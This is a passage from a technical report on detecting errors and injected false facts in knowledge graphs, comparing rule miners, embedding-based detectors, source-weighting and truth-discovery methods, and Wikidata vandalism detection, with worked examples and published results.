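Melo and Paulheim first tested the detector on nine datasets, including records of four academic conferences, data on Nobel Prizes and a subset of Freebase. They corrupted 1% of the triples by replacing the tail, in one version with any entity and in another with an entity of the same class. The second version was possible only for the seven datasets with class information. The table shows the number of true triples ranked as more suspicious than the average error, as a percentage of all triples in the graph. A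 perfect ranking would score close to 0%, and a random one about 50%.

| Method | ISWC 2013 conference, any entity | ISWC 2013 conference, same class | Nobel Prizes, any entity | Nobel Prizes, same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaTyBRED (types and paths) | 0.3% | 2.3% | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Paths only | 0.5% | 1.7% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Types only | 10.2% | 51.2% | 8.4% | 52.6% |
| SDValidate | 32.6% | 46.7% | 28.6% | 49.5% |

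Once the false tail had the right class, the methods based on types did about as well as chance. Paths still helped detect errors, though much less in the Nobel data than in the conference data. In a graph of a million triples, even the best same-class result in the table, 1.7%, would mean that 17,000 true triples rank ahead of the average error. These scores are also somewhat optimistic, because Melo and Paulheim reported the best of six configurations for each dataset. PaTyBRED beat three embedding models on this measure in every test, but those models date from 2017 or earlier, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

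Melo and Paulheim tested PaTyBRED on DBpedia and NELL without adding errors, checking by hand the 100 triples it ranked as most suspicious. On NELL, 45 were wrong when each classifier used 10 inputs, and 86 were wrong with 25. The published chart for DBpedia appears to show 89 errors with 10 inputs and 80 with 25. Many of the remaining triples were true but had a head or tail with missing or wrong class information. NELL had 48 of these with 10 inputs and nine with 25.

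These figures measure precision at the very top of the ranking and leave recall unknown. Some of the errors were also easy to catch with a type check. One triple, for example, gave the American football player Alan Ricard's former team as Buffalo Bill, the showman, instead of the Buffalo Bills.

On large graphs, PaTyBRED mostly checked types. Paths made up between 36% and 48% of the selected inputs for the conference datasets, but only 6% for DBpedia and 3% for NELL. Its success with same-class errors on small, densely connected datasets may therefore not extend to the graphs that most need a filter. Using random replacements as false training examples may add to the problem, because only 13% to 32% of them had the right class in the test datasets, which leaves relatively few type-consistent errors to learn from.

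### Turning decision trees into constraints

A classifier's score gives an operator little to inspect, so Melo and Paulheim also trained PaTyBRED with decision trees, which sort pairs through a series of yes-or-no tests. If most examples at the end of a branch are false, the tests along that branch describe a combination to forbid. The program translates these branches into SHACL-SPARQL, the part of SHACL that allows database queries in constraints.

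The constraint it learned for citizenship in YAGO amounts to

$$\text{citizenOf}(x,z) \Rightarrow \text{Country}(z) \wedge \big(\text{bornInCountry}(x,z) \vee \text{graduatedInCountry}(x,z)\big).$$

The last two conditions represent paths through a birthplace and a university. Curie's French citizenship passes because she graduated from the University of Paris. The constraint requires each citizenship to be among the countries these paths reach, which the query can test but SHACL Core can't express. SHACL Core can require two sets of values to be identical, but that check would fail if Curie had only one citizenship on record, because her paths lead to both Poland and France.

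AMIE's rule infers citizenship from a birthplace, while this constraint works in reverse and requires a birthplace or a degree to support the citizenship. It therefore does flag triples that nothing predicts. If the graph lacked Curie's university, the constraint would flag her true French citizenship. It would also flag the new citizenship of anyone who emigrated after graduating, as Melo and Paulheim acknowledge. But it would catch a false Austrian citizenship for Curie, unless the attacker also added a degree from Vienna.

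Of 646 DBpedia relations, 440 received a learned constraint. Only 94 of these constraints used paths, and the other 346 tested just the classes of the head and tail. Even so, in a manual comparison on DBpedia, the learned constraints found more wrong triples with correct types than domain and range restrictions mined from the same graph.

The operator can choose how strict the constraints are. If the program accepts only branches made up entirely of artificial errors, no triple it trained on will break the resulting constraint, so the constraint can't find errors already in the training data, but it can check new triples. Melo and Paulheim suggest treating less certain constraints as warnings.

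### Gaps, exceptions and rare relations

A rule miner learns from the facts in the graph, so missing facts can make true ones look wrong. Melo and Paulheim give the example of rivers in DBpedia, which may list both the countries a river flows through and the country where it reaches the sea. The country at the mouth should always be one of the countries the river flows through, so a classifier learns to rely on that link. If the graph doesn't list the countries a river flows through, the true country of its mouth looks suspicious.

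If an attacker changes the list of countries a river flows through, the true triple about the river's mouth may rank as more suspicious than the false one, because the mouth relation depends more on the list of countries than the list depends on the mouth. An operator who deleted the top-ranked triple would then remove a true fact and keep the injected one.

Repeated errors cause a different problem, because they look like regularities. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Inductive Logic Programming*, note that YAGO3 is more than 95% accurate overall, but mistakes in a few extraction rules can produce systematic errors in particular relations. A miner would count those errors as support for a rule, and might then learn that rule and flag the correct triples that differ from it.

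Unusual but true facts also cause false alarms. PaTyBRED flagged the Alan Turing Institute's location in the British Library because no other organisation in DBpedia was located in a library. It also flagged two newspapers founded by political parties, since founders are normally people. A learned constraint for biological kingdoms failed for every phylum, the level just below kingdom, because it required support from a family, genus or phylum, which a phylum's own entry can't have. The program had treated phyla as outliers because they are so rare compared with species. An expert can read the constraint and fix it by adding one more path, which isn't possible with a classifier's score.

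Reliable rules are hard to mine for relations with few triples. Melo and Paulheim required at least 50 supporting cases for a constraint in their DBpedia comparison, and 206 of the 646 relations ended up without one. Galárraga and colleagues chose a proportional threshold so that small relations would still get rules, but 1% of a relation with 50 triples is less than one supporting case. Rare relations therefore go unchecked if the threshold is strict and get rules based on coincidence if it is loose. An attacker whose aim allows a choice of relation can pick a rare one, with a good chance that no reliable rule applies.

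## Scoring triples with embeddings

Mined rules leave many triples unchecked because no rule makes a prediction about them. An embedding model can score any triple whose entities and relation were in its training data. It represents each entity and relation with an embedding, a list of numbers that describes a point or an arrow in space. The model then does arithmetic on the triple's embeddings to compute a plausibility score, which measures how well the triple fits the rest of the graph.

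### The TransE score

In 2013, Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, introduced TransE, the model behind most of the detectors below. TransE treats a relation as a step from head to tail. Adding the relation's vector $r$ to the head's vector $h$ should lead to a point near the tail's vector $t$, so the score is the length of the gap that remains:

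$$d(h,r,t) = \lVert h + r - t \rVert.$$

A short distance means a good fit. In an invented example, the vector for Curie is (1, 2) and the vector for "born in" is (2, 0), so their sum is (3, 2).

| Tail | Vector | $h + r - t$ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | (3, 2.1) | (0, −0.1) | 0.1 |
| Kraków | (3, 2.4) | (0, −0.4) | 0.4 |
| Radium | (−4, 5) | (7, −3) | about 7.6 |

A threshold of 1 stops only Radium. (Real vectors have more dimensions, often 50 or 100, and TransE keeps every entity's vector at length 1, which the example ignores.)

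A threshold of 0.25 would stop Kraków too, but it would also flag every true birthplace with a distance above 0.25. Lowering the threshold can't solve this in general, because similar entities have similar scores. Warsaw and Kraków are 0.3 apart in the example, so for any head and any relation,

$$\lvert d(h,r,\text{Warsaw}) - d(h,r,\text{Kraków}) \rvert \le 0.3.$$

When an embedding model scores a triple by the distance between the predicted tail and the actual tail, the triangle inequality implies that swapping the tail changes the score by at most the distance between the old and new tails. Training tends to put similar entities, such as two Polish cities, close together because they occur in similar triples, so an attacker who swaps a true tail for a similar entity changes the score very little.

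Another model, DistMult, multiplies the three vectors position by position and adds up the results. A high score means a good fit. Since the order of multiplication doesn't matter, DistMult gives (Warsaw, born in, Marie Curie) the same score as the true triple. ComplEx avoids this by using complex numbers. The choice of model made little difference when Zhang and colleagues used all three to find errors in a benchmark drawn from Freebase. Of the 5% of triples each model ranked most suspicious, 48% to 49% were false.

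### Training with random replacements

TransE, like the PaTyBRED classifier, makes its own false examples by replacing the head or tail of a stored triple with a random entity. This is called negative sampling. For each pair of a stored triple $(h,r,t)$ and its replacement $(h',r,t')$, the training loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; \gamma + d(h,r,t) - d(h',r,t')\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is a margin. Training adjusts the vectors until the stored triple's distance is shorter than the replacement's by at least the margin.

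With a margin of 1, comparing Warsaw with Radium gives 1 + 0.1 − 7.6, which is below zero, so the loss is zero and the vectors don't move. Comparing Warsaw with Kraków gives a loss of 0.7, so training would move them apart, but that comparison is rare. Bordes and colleagues' main benchmark, FB15k, has 14,951 entities from Freebase. They drew one replacement per triple in each pass through the data, for at most 1,000 passes. If half the replacements change the tail, a given triple has only about a 3% chance of being compared with a given false tail during training. Other triples move the same vectors, but the model still gets little direct training in distinguishing a birthplace from a similar city.

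Negative sampling also relies on every stored triple being true. If an injected fact is already in the graph, training shortens its distance just as it does for a true fact.

### Link prediction, classification and error detection

Researchers test embedding scores on three tasks, and a good result on one says little about the others.

Link prediction hides the head or tail of a true triple and ranks every entity as a candidate to fill the gap. On FB15k, Bordes and colleagues found the correct entity in the top ten 47.1% of the time, after removing other known correct answers from the ranking. This was better than the competing methods of 2013 and useful for completing a graph, but a filter that flagged every new triple outside the top ten would flag about half of the true ones.

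Triple classification is the task of judging whether each triple in a test set is true, and usually half of them are. It requires a distance threshold, and no single threshold suits every relation. True birthplaces might all lie within a distance of 1, for example, while the true tails of "influenced" might be up to 3 away. In *Does William Shakespeare REALLY Write Hamlet?*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2017) chose the threshold for each relation that gave the highest accuracy on a set of labelled triples. With these thresholds, TransE classified 81.3% of test triples correctly after training on a version of FB15k with 10% added errors. If its mistakes were spread evenly across true and false triples, it would wrongly flag about 19% of the true ones. The thresholds also depend on the labelled false triples, which Xie and colleagues had to make themselves.

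Unsupervised error detection starts with a graph that contains errors but no labels identifying them. The model trains on every triple as if it were true, then ranks those same triples by score. Training on an error can adjust the vectors to fit it, which improves its score. This can't happen in classification, because the test triples stay out of the training data. Checking new triples before they enter the graph resembles classification, since the model hasn't trained on them, while periodically checking the triples already in the graph is error detection.

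The performance of PTransE, which extends TransE with paths through the graph, depends heavily on the task. *Triple Trustworthiness Measurement for Knowledge Graph* (Jia, Xiang and Chen, 2019) reports that PTransE classified 94.1% of triples correctly, against 86.8% for TransE. But when Xie and colleagues used PTransE to find errors in its own training graph, it did much worse than TransE. They explain that its scores work only for comparing a true triple with its own replacement, whereas error detection has to rank all the triples together.

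### Giving doubtful triples less weight

Errors in the training data also make the scores of other triples less reliable. When Xie and colleagues added false triples equal in number to 40% of FB15k's training set, TransE ranked the right entity in the top ten 51.8% of the time, down from 64.7%. Their method, confidence-aware knowledge representation learning (CKRL), gives each triple a confidence score and multiplies its training loss by that score, so that doubtful triples have less effect on the vectors.

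Every triple starts with a confidence of 1. If its distance isn't shorter than its random replacement's by the full margin, CKRL multiplies the confidence by 0.9. Otherwise, it adds 0.0001, up to a maximum of 1. A triple that fails once at the start therefore needs 1,000 successes to return to 1. CKRL combines this confidence with two measures based on paths of at most two steps between the head and tail. The first is how often such a path occurs together with the relation, and the second is how closely the path's vectors add up to the relation's vector.

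For the test, Xie and colleagues added errors like (Jane Austen, write, Hamlet), in which the replacement entity had already appeared in the same position with the same relation. They left out easy errors like (Soccer, write, Hamlet). At 10% recall, CKRL's precision was between 84% and 94%, depending on the share of errors. The smallest test set had 46,408 false triples, so 10% recall leaves nearly 42,000 of them in the graph.

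CKRL would probably not reduce the weight of the Kraków triple. With the invented vectors, the triple's distance is 0.4. Replacing Kraków with a random entity like Radium increases the distance by far more than the margin, so the triple's confidence would stay at 1.

*Guiding Graph Embeddings using Path-Ranking Methods for Error Detection* (Bougiatiotis, Fasoulis and colleagues, 2020) weights triples using a separate detector, PaTyBRED, which is Melo and Paulheim's classifier based on types and paths. It multiplies each triple's TransE loss by the triple's PaTyBRED score raised to the fifth power. A triple that scores 0.9 keeps 59% of its weight, while one that scores 0.5 keeps only 3%.

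They tested this method, PRGE, on FB15k, on WN18 (drawn from the dictionary database WordNet) and on a graph extracted by software from dementia research abstracts. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC) with 10% added errors. AUC is the chance that a random false triple ranks as more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | WN18, random errors | FB15k, type-consistent errors | Dementia, random errors |
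|---|---|---|---|
| PRGE | 0.974 | 0.847 | 0.573 |
| PaTyBRED | 0.967 | 0.906 | 0.567 |
| CKRL | 0.889 | 0.801 | 0.551 |
| TransE | 0.725 | 0.735 | 0.570 |

On FB15k, the only one of the three datasets with type-consistent errors, PaTyBRED did better on its own than as a guide for embeddings. An operator who only wants to find errors might not need the embeddings, although Bougiatiotis and colleagues point out that embeddings are useful for other tasks.

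No method did much better than guessing on the dementia graph, partly because the graph was sparse, with about 135,000 triples for 48,000 entities. The graph also contained extraction errors before any more were added, and the test counted those original errors as true triples, so a detector that correctly ranked one as suspicious would get a lower score.

To check for those original errors, three experts read the 100 triples that PRGE ranked as most suspicious, along with the sentences they came from. Each expert judged more than 85 of them to be errors. One was (Denmark, part of, Neurons), from a sentence in which "DA" was part of a protein's name. The experts also counted triples as errors if they were too general or too specific to be useful, such as one stating that cells are part of a brain region, so the share of false triples was probably lower than 85%.

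### KGTtm's three levels

Jia and colleagues' detector, KGTtm, combines three kinds of evidence. At the entity level, it measures how strongly the head and tail are connected, whatever the relation. As in Google's PageRank, a fixed amount of "resource" flows out from the head along the graph's links, and the detector measures how much reaches the tail. For example, Curie would probably be more strongly connected to Kraków than to a random village in Peru.

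At the relation level, KGTtm converts the TransE distance into a number between 0 and 1:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(\delta_r - d)}},$$

where $\delta_r$ is the relation's threshold and $\lambda$ sets how sharply $P$ changes around it. A triple exactly at the threshold gets 0.5. At the level of the whole graph, a neural network reads up to three paths from head to tail and estimates how well they support the triple. A path from Osama bin Laden through his birthplace, Riyadh, to Saudi Arabia supports his Saudi nationality, for instance. A second network then merges the three results.

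On their own, the entity, relation and graph levels classified 81.1%, 86.8% and 88.1% of test triples correctly. Together they reached 97.7%, or 98.1% with a different embedding model. As in Xie and colleagues' test, the replacements used to make false triples had appeared in the same position before. But half the test triples were false, and KGTtm had been trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of the same kind.

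KGTtm performed much worse under harder conditions. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on a reduced version of FB15k with 5% errors, only 57.9% of the 5% most suspicious triples were false. The smaller share of errors explains much of the drop from 97.7% accuracy, but not all of it. If KGTtm misclassified 2.3% of true triples and 2.3% of false ones, its precision on a graph with 5% errors would be about 69%. The lack of labels for the hidden errors may explain some of the remaining drop.

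### CAGED and later detectors

CAGED, Zhang and colleagues' own detector, treats every triple as a node and compares two views of it. The first view links the triple to others that share its head, and the second links it to others that share its tail. For the Kraków triple, the first view contains other facts about Curie, and the second contains other facts about Kraków.

A neural network summarises each view as a vector, ignoring neighbouring triples that seem barely related, since these may be errors themselves. Training uses contrastive learning, which pulls the two vectors for the same triple together and pushes vectors for different triples apart. CAGED then gives a triple high confidence if its two vectors are similar and its TransE distance is short. It may not flag Curie's false birthplace, because the facts around Curie and around Kraków both concern Poland and might not differ enough.

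Zhang and colleagues tested CAGED on three graphs with 5% added errors. They say only that they prepared the data as the CKRL and KGTtm studies did, which suggests that the errors were type-consistent. The table gives each method's precision among the triples it ranked as most suspicious.

| Method | FB15K, top 1% | FB15K, top 5% | WN18RR, top 1% | WN18RR, top 5% | NELL-995, top 1% | NELL-995, top 5% |
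|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGED | 85.2% | 59.5% | 82.6% | 46.9% | 85.0% | 51.6% |
| KGTtm | 81.5% | 57.9% | 77.0% | 39.6% | 80.8% | 48.1% |
| CKRL | 78.9% | 57.4% | 67.5% | 34.9% | 73.5% | 45.0% |
| TransE | 75.6% | 48.8% | 58.1% | 33.1% | 65.9% | 38.3% |

Because 5% of the triples were false, the precision figures for the top 5% are also the recall. On FB15K, CAGED found 59.5% of the errors and flagged about 2.1% of the true triples. At the same rates, in a graph of a million triples with 100 injected facts and no other errors, CAGED would catch about 60 of the injected facts and flag about 21,000 true triples.

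Both parts of the score contributed. On NELL-995, precision in the top 5% was 38.3%, the same as TransE, when Zhang and colleagues trained CAGED without the contrast between views, and 44.3% when they trained it with only the contrast. They also hand-labelled more than 5,000 triples from KnowLife, a medical graph. This would have been a rare test on genuine errors, but they published only a plot of the scores, without precision or recall.

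Niu and colleagues still presented CAGED as a representative detector in 2025, but newer detectors build on similar ideas. *Error Detection on Knowledge Graphs with Triple Embedding* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents TripleNet, which adds a triple's TransE distance to a measure of how much the triple differs from its neighbours. On DBpedia with 5% errors, its precision was 84.4% among the 1% of triples it ranked most suspicious and 49.7% among the top 5%. The test errors were randomly swapped relations and links between unrelated entities, which an attacker would have little reason to choose.

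*ADKGD* (Wu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) appears to be one of the strongest recent detectors that use only the graph. It trains two networks side by side. One keeps separate vectors for the head, relation and tail, while the other compresses the triple into a single vector, and training encourages the two to give similar scores. Wu and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier detectors on FB15K, WN18RR and NELL-995, the benchmarks Zhang and colleagues used for CAGED.

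*Type Information-Assisted Self-Supervised Knowledge Graph Denoising* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses entity types instead. Its program compresses the graph, rebuilds it from the types and connections it has kept, and flags any triple it fails to rebuild. It's designed for errors like one in NELL that treats Rupert Murdoch as a city controlling News Corporation. The method would probably accept the Kraków triple, because a person born in a city is a normal combination of types.

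Other recent detectors use text or language models. *Less is More* (2025), for example, describes a system that uses a judge model to rate each extracted triple and removes those with low ratings. Later sections cover such judges and CCA, a detector that combines text with the graph.

### Plausible falsehoods and surprising truths

All these detectors measure how well a triple fits the graph, not whether it is true. The difference is easy to miss because researchers often define errors as misfits. *Harnessing Diverse Perspectives* (2025), which describes a detector built from several language-model agents, calls a triple incorrect if its head or tail "does not align with the relation". Its example is (Harvard University, is located in, New York). But many universities are in New York, and this triple is false only because Harvard is in Massachusetts. Sun and colleagues say they exclude such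 errors because outside facts to check against are usually missing.

Conversely, a true but surprising fact can score poorly. Most facts about Curie's adult life involve France, so training may put her vector close to those of French scientists. Adding the "born in" vector could then lead to a point nearer Paris than Warsaw, making her true birthplace look less plausible than a false one. A strict threshold would remove some of these surprising facts, which users most need to look up because they are hard to guess from everything else.

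Facts about obscure entities are hard to judge because few triples constrain those entities' vectors. Suppose a chemist has only one triple in the graph, an injected birthplace. No other triple affects the chemist's vector, so training can put it wherever the false triple fits best. The injected fact would then get a high plausibility score in a sweep.

Published tests provide little evidence about such cases. FB15k includes only entities and relations with at least 100 mentions in Freebase. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on three graphs, CAGED did better on FB15k, where an average entity is the tail of 18.7 triples, than on the other two, where the average is about two. This is only a hint, because the graphs also differ in other ways.

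TransE learns a vector for each entity during training, so a new entity has none. A filter that checks triples on entry therefore can't score one about a newly added chemist. It can accept the triple, which an attacker could exploit by inventing an entity, or hold it until the next training run. The model then trains on the triple as a true fact unless the operator leaves it out. Sun and colleagues' method might cope better, since it starts from an entity's type and builds the rest of its vector from its neighbours. But the new entity's type and neighbours may come from the same contributor as the triple. Contributors can also distort the vectors of existing entities by adding triples, which a later section covers.

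### What calibration can mend

An operator can't tell from a raw distance of 0.4 how likely a triple is to be false. Calibration converts scores into probabilities that match how often triples with those scores are true. KGTtm's formula produces numbers between 0 and 1, but they aren't necessarily calibrated. With a threshold of 1 and $\lambda = 5$, the formula gives Warsaw 0.99, Kraków 0.95 and Radium almost 0. Kraków's 0.95 would be a calibrated probability only if about 95% of triples with that score were true.

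Calibrating each relation separately makes scores comparable between relations, so an operator can use one cut-off for the whole graph. Calibration can also correct for how common errors are. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of true and false triples gives a triple a 90% chance of being false, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only one triple in 1,000 is false in the actual graph, the odds drop to 9 to 999, or a chance of about 0.9%. This correction could stop an operator from deleting many true facts. Calibrating obscure entities separately could show how uninformative their scores are.

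Calibration can't add information that the score lacks, however. It normally keeps triples within a relation in the same order, so if Paris scores better than Warsaw as Curie's birthplace, it will still do so afterwards. Calibration also needs labelled triples that resemble the ones the filter will check. If the false examples were made by random replacement, the probabilities apply only to errors of that kind, and an attacker who picks a false fact because it scores well can get it a probability of 0.95.

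## Weighting triples by their source

Embedding scores can't reliably separate (Marie Curie, born in, Kraków) from the Warsaw triple, because the two cities fit the graph about equally well. But one triple might come from an encyclopedia and the other from a website that appeared last week. To use that difference in sources, a filter needs a record of where each triple came from and an estimate of how reliable each source is.

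### Attaching a source to a triple

A plain RDF triple has no place to record its source. Named graphs add one by giving each triple a fourth element, the name of the graph it belongs to. A pipeline can put all the triples from one web page into their own graph, then record the page's address, the date and the extraction program once for the whole graph. This becomes awkward when each triple has its own history, since every triple then needs a separate graph.

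RDF-star, an extension of RDF, lets a whole triple serve as the head of another, so a builder can attach a source directly to (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). But if a program read this fact on Page A in 2019 and again on Page B in 2024, the triple has two sources and two dates, and nothing shows which date belongs to which page. RDF 1.2, W3C's revision of the standard, avoids this by letting the builder give each source's statement of the triple its own identifier.

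PROV, a W3C vocabulary from 2013, supplies terms for recording where data came from. It distinguishes entities (such as a page or a triple), activities (such as an extraction run) and agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible). A pipeline can record which run produced a triple, which page the run used and which company published the page. An operator who later learns that the page was an attacker's can find every triple that came from it.

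Wikidata has its own format, in which each statement can have references, such as the title of a biography and the date when the editor consulted it. Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli (2017), in *Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata*, note that the project demands reliable sources, as Wikipedia does. But the contributor writes the reference. Someone who adds Kraków can cite a real biography that gives Warsaw, and the statement will look well sourced until somebody opens the book. Wikidata's software separately logs the account and time of each edit, which a contributor can't choose so freely. (A later section covers tests of change history and access control with language-model agents.)

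Pipelines often lose provenance when they merge duplicates. An RDF graph is a set, so a triple found on ten pages appears in it once. If the pipeline keeps only the first page as the source, a filter cannot distinguish a widely reported fact from one with a single source. If that page turns out to be an attacker's, an operator who removes it may also delete a true triple that the nine other, legitimate pages support. To prevent this, the pipeline can keep a separate record for every combination of triple, page, program and time, even if the language model receives only the merged graph.

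### How truth discovery works

Truth discovery estimates the accuracy of sources and the truth of their claims together. A source gains trust when its claims appear to be true, and a claim gains credibility when trusted sources make it. Because a graph has a fixed form, a program can easily find and compare all claims with the same head and relation. With free text, it would first have to work out whether two sentences are about the same thing.

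A basic version is the Accu model, which Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava introduced in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009). It assumes that Curie has one true birthplace and $n$ possible false ones. A source with accuracy $A$ gives the true one with probability $A$ and any particular false one with probability $(1-A)/n$. When a source gives Kraków, the evidence for Kraków grows by the ratio of these two probabilities. For independent sources the ratios multiply, so their logarithms add up, and each source in effect casts a vote of

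$$\ln\frac{nA}{1-A}.$$

Suppose that $n = 10$, one source with accuracy 0.9 gives Warsaw, and two sources with accuracy 0.6 give Kraków. The vote for Warsaw is $\ln 90 \approx 4.50$. Each vote for Kraków is $\ln 15 \approx 2.71$, for a total of 5.42, so Kraków wins. If one Kraków source copied the other and the two count only once, Warsaw wins.

| Kraków sources | Vote for Warsaw | Vote for Kraków | Probability of Warsaw | Probability of Kraków |
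|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as two | 4.50 | 5.42 | 28% | 69% |
| Count as one | 4.50 | 2.71 | 79% | 13% |

(The remaining probability belongs to the other nine cities.)

Two mediocre sources can outweigh a good one because independent sources with random errors rarely give the same wrong city. The effect grows with the number of false values, and in this example Kraków wins whenever $n$ is above 4. An attacker's websites agree because the same person wrote them, but the formula still counts their agreement as evidence.

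Nobody knows the sources' accuracies in advance. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual procedure for estimating them. The program gives every source a starting accuracy, such as 0.8, and calculates the probability of each claim. It then resets each source's accuracy to the average probability of its claims and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change.

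Repeating the rounds can reinforce a wrong majority. If the three sources in the example make no other claims, the first round lowers the Warsaw source's accuracy to 0.28 and raises that of the Kraków sources to 0.69. In the second round, Kraków's probability rises to about 98%. The accuracy of sources with many other claims would change much less, since one birthplace has little effect on their average.

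An obscure chemist's birthplace may appear in only one source. There is then no other claim to compare it with, and the formula gives it a probability equal to that source's accuracy. The filter has to rely on what the source got right about other facts.

### Copies and coordinated websites

False claims were spreading from site to site well before language models. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues mention a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*. If a program treats each repetition as an independent source, it can accept a widely copied rumour over the truth.

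Shared mistakes are a useful clue to copying. Under the Accu model with ten false values, two independent sources of accuracy 0.6 agree on the true value 36% of the time, but on the same false value only 1.6% of the time, so two sites that share many errors are probably related. However, the program has to identify which values are false. If the copies have already made Kraków look true, their agreement on it no longer suggests copying.

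An attacker can also avoid sharing many errors. If its websites copy true facts from different places and agree on only one false birthplace, a copy detector has only that shared error as evidence of copying. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues left copying out of their model because scaling copy detection to billions of sources was still an open problem.

Several inaccurate sources can outvote an accurate one. With ten false values, a website that is wrong four times out of five still has a positive vote, about 0.92. Five such websites have a combined vote of 4.58, which is more than the vote of the source with accuracy 0.9. New websites start with an accuracy of 0.8 and a vote of 3.69 each, so two are enough to outvote that source.

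An operator can limit this by giving new sources a low starting accuracy, or by counting all websites with the same owner as one source. The second measure doesn't work if the owner hides the connection between the sites. Dong and colleagues, in one of their methods, ignored sources with too few claims to move their accuracy from the starting value. That would exclude a website set up to publish one false fact, but it would also exclude an accurate page that is the only source on an obscure chemist.

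### Knowledge Vault and Knowledge-Based Trust

The largest test of source weighting in this report comes from Knowledge Vault, a Google project that used 16 programs to extract triples from the web. By July 2014 it had 2.8 billion triples from over two billion pages. Many were wrong because a program had misread the page, and earlier work by the same team had found that such errors were far more common than false claims on the pages. A method that doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error will underrate the reliability of accurate pages that the programs misread.

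Dong and colleagues illustrate the problem with Barack Obama's nationality. Five programs read eight pages. Four of the pages give the USA, two give Kenya and two give no nationality. If each combination of page and program counts as a source, the USA and Kenya get 12 votes each, because two of the programs often extract Kenya, or another wrong value, from pages that don't contain it.

The Knowledge-Based Trust method first estimates whether the page contains the claim. Each extraction program has a chance $R$ of extracting a claim that is on the page and a chance $Q$ of extracting one that isn't. If a program extracts the claim, the method multiplies the odds that the page contains it by $R/Q$. If the program doesn't extract it, the method multiplies the odds by $(1-R)/(1-Q)$. With the starting values $R = 0.8$ and $Q = 0.2$, these factors are 4 and 1/4. When one program finds Kenya on a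 page and the other four don't, the odds fall by a factor of 64.

The method then estimates which claims are true, how accurate each page is and how good each program is, and repeats the cycle. This keeps a bad program's errors from lowering the estimated accuracy of an accurate page. If all the programs find the injected claim about Kraków on the attacker's page, the method attributes it to the page rather than to a program error, and whether it accepts the claim depends on the page's estimated accuracy.

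Calibration depended heavily on the sources' starting accuracies. Dong and colleagues grouped triples by predicted probability and measured the average squared gap between the prediction and the actual share of true triples. The gap was 0.042, a typical error of about 20 percentage points, when every source started with the same accuracy, and 0.004, or about 6 points, when the starting accuracies came from a comparison with Freebase. With the Freebase start, the older method that doesn't separate the two kinds of error did almost as well, scoring 0.0043. But separating them improved the ranking of triples, raising the area under the precision-recall curve (roughly, precision averaged over all levels of recall) from 0.630 to 0.693.

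These results may overstate how well a filter would work. Freebase supplied both the test labels and the starting accuracies. Of the roughly 1.15 billion triples labelled false, 0.56 billion broke a type rule or failed a similar basic check, for example by listing an athlete's weight as over 1,000 pounds. The estimates also missed many true facts. Among triples that Freebase confirmed, 26% had an estimated chance below 0.1 of being on the page, although some of those may have been extraction errors.

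The method could assess only a minority of sources. It found at least five correctly extracted triples on about 119 million of over two billion pages, and on 5.6 million of 26 million websites. Over a billion pages had only one triple. For such pages, Dong and colleagues can pool the evidence from the whole website, which gives better estimates but means that a page is judged by the site's reputation. An attacker who can post on a well-regarded site could benefit from that.

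Where there was enough evidence, a site's accuracy was very different from its popularity. Dong and colleagues checked 100 websites with trust scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5. Of 15 celebrity gossip sites, 14 ranked in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. An attacker therefore can't earn a high trust score just by attracting links.

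However, a site can earn a high accuracy score from easy facts. Of the 15 high-scoring sites that failed the check, 12 had too few non-trivial facts, like a site about Hindi films whose triples mostly record that the films are in Hindi. An attacker could fill a new site with 99 copied facts and add one false birthplace. If the method accepts the copied facts, the site's estimated accuracy can approach 0.99 and its vote 6.90, enough to outweigh a single honest source with accuracy 0.9. Dong and colleagues suggest giving very common facts less weight, which would make this attack more work.

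### Weights set by the user

Instead of learning accuracies, a system can let the operator set them. *Towards Knowledge Graphs Validation through Weighted Knowledge Sources* (Huaman, Tauqeer and Fensel, 2021) presents a tool that looks up the same entity in several databases and compares the values. Each database has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A triple's score is the weighted average of how closely its value matches the value in each database.

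They tested the tool on the names, phone numbers and addresses of 50 hotels in Tyrol, using Google Places, OpenStreetMap and Yandex Places. The F-measure, which combines precision and recall, was at least 75%, and addresses caused the most trouble. The tool took about 15 minutes for 2,530 entries. All three databases had equal weights, so the test doesn't show whether weighting helped.

With a fixed list of sources, an attacker can't gain votes by launching more websites. However, a correct fact scores low if few databases contain it. With three equal weights, a correct value found in only one database scores about 0.33, and the tool's default threshold for a whole entry is 0.5. The operator also has to watch for databases that share a source. DBpedia takes its facts from Wikipedia, and Wikidata's editors have imported many from there, so one false Wikipedia edit could appear in both.

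### Vandalism detection on Wikidata

In 2017, iPhone users who asked for Bulgaria's national anthem got the answer "Despacito", a pop song, because someone had vandalised the country's Wikidata entry. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to detect such edits, recounts the case. Wikidata is useful for testing source weighting because it has real abuse and a public record of who made every edit.

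The most detailed comparison of detectors comes from a competition at the WSDM conference on web search and data mining. Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues (2017), in *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017*, assembled 82 million human edits from October 2012 to June 2016. They labelled an edit as vandalism if a privileged editor had undone it with the "rollback" tool. This gave 198,147 cases, about 0.24% of the edits. In a manual check, 86% of the labelled cases were vandalism. Heindorf and colleagues estimate that another 800,000 cases of vandalism were not labelled, so a detector's measured recall does not account for them.

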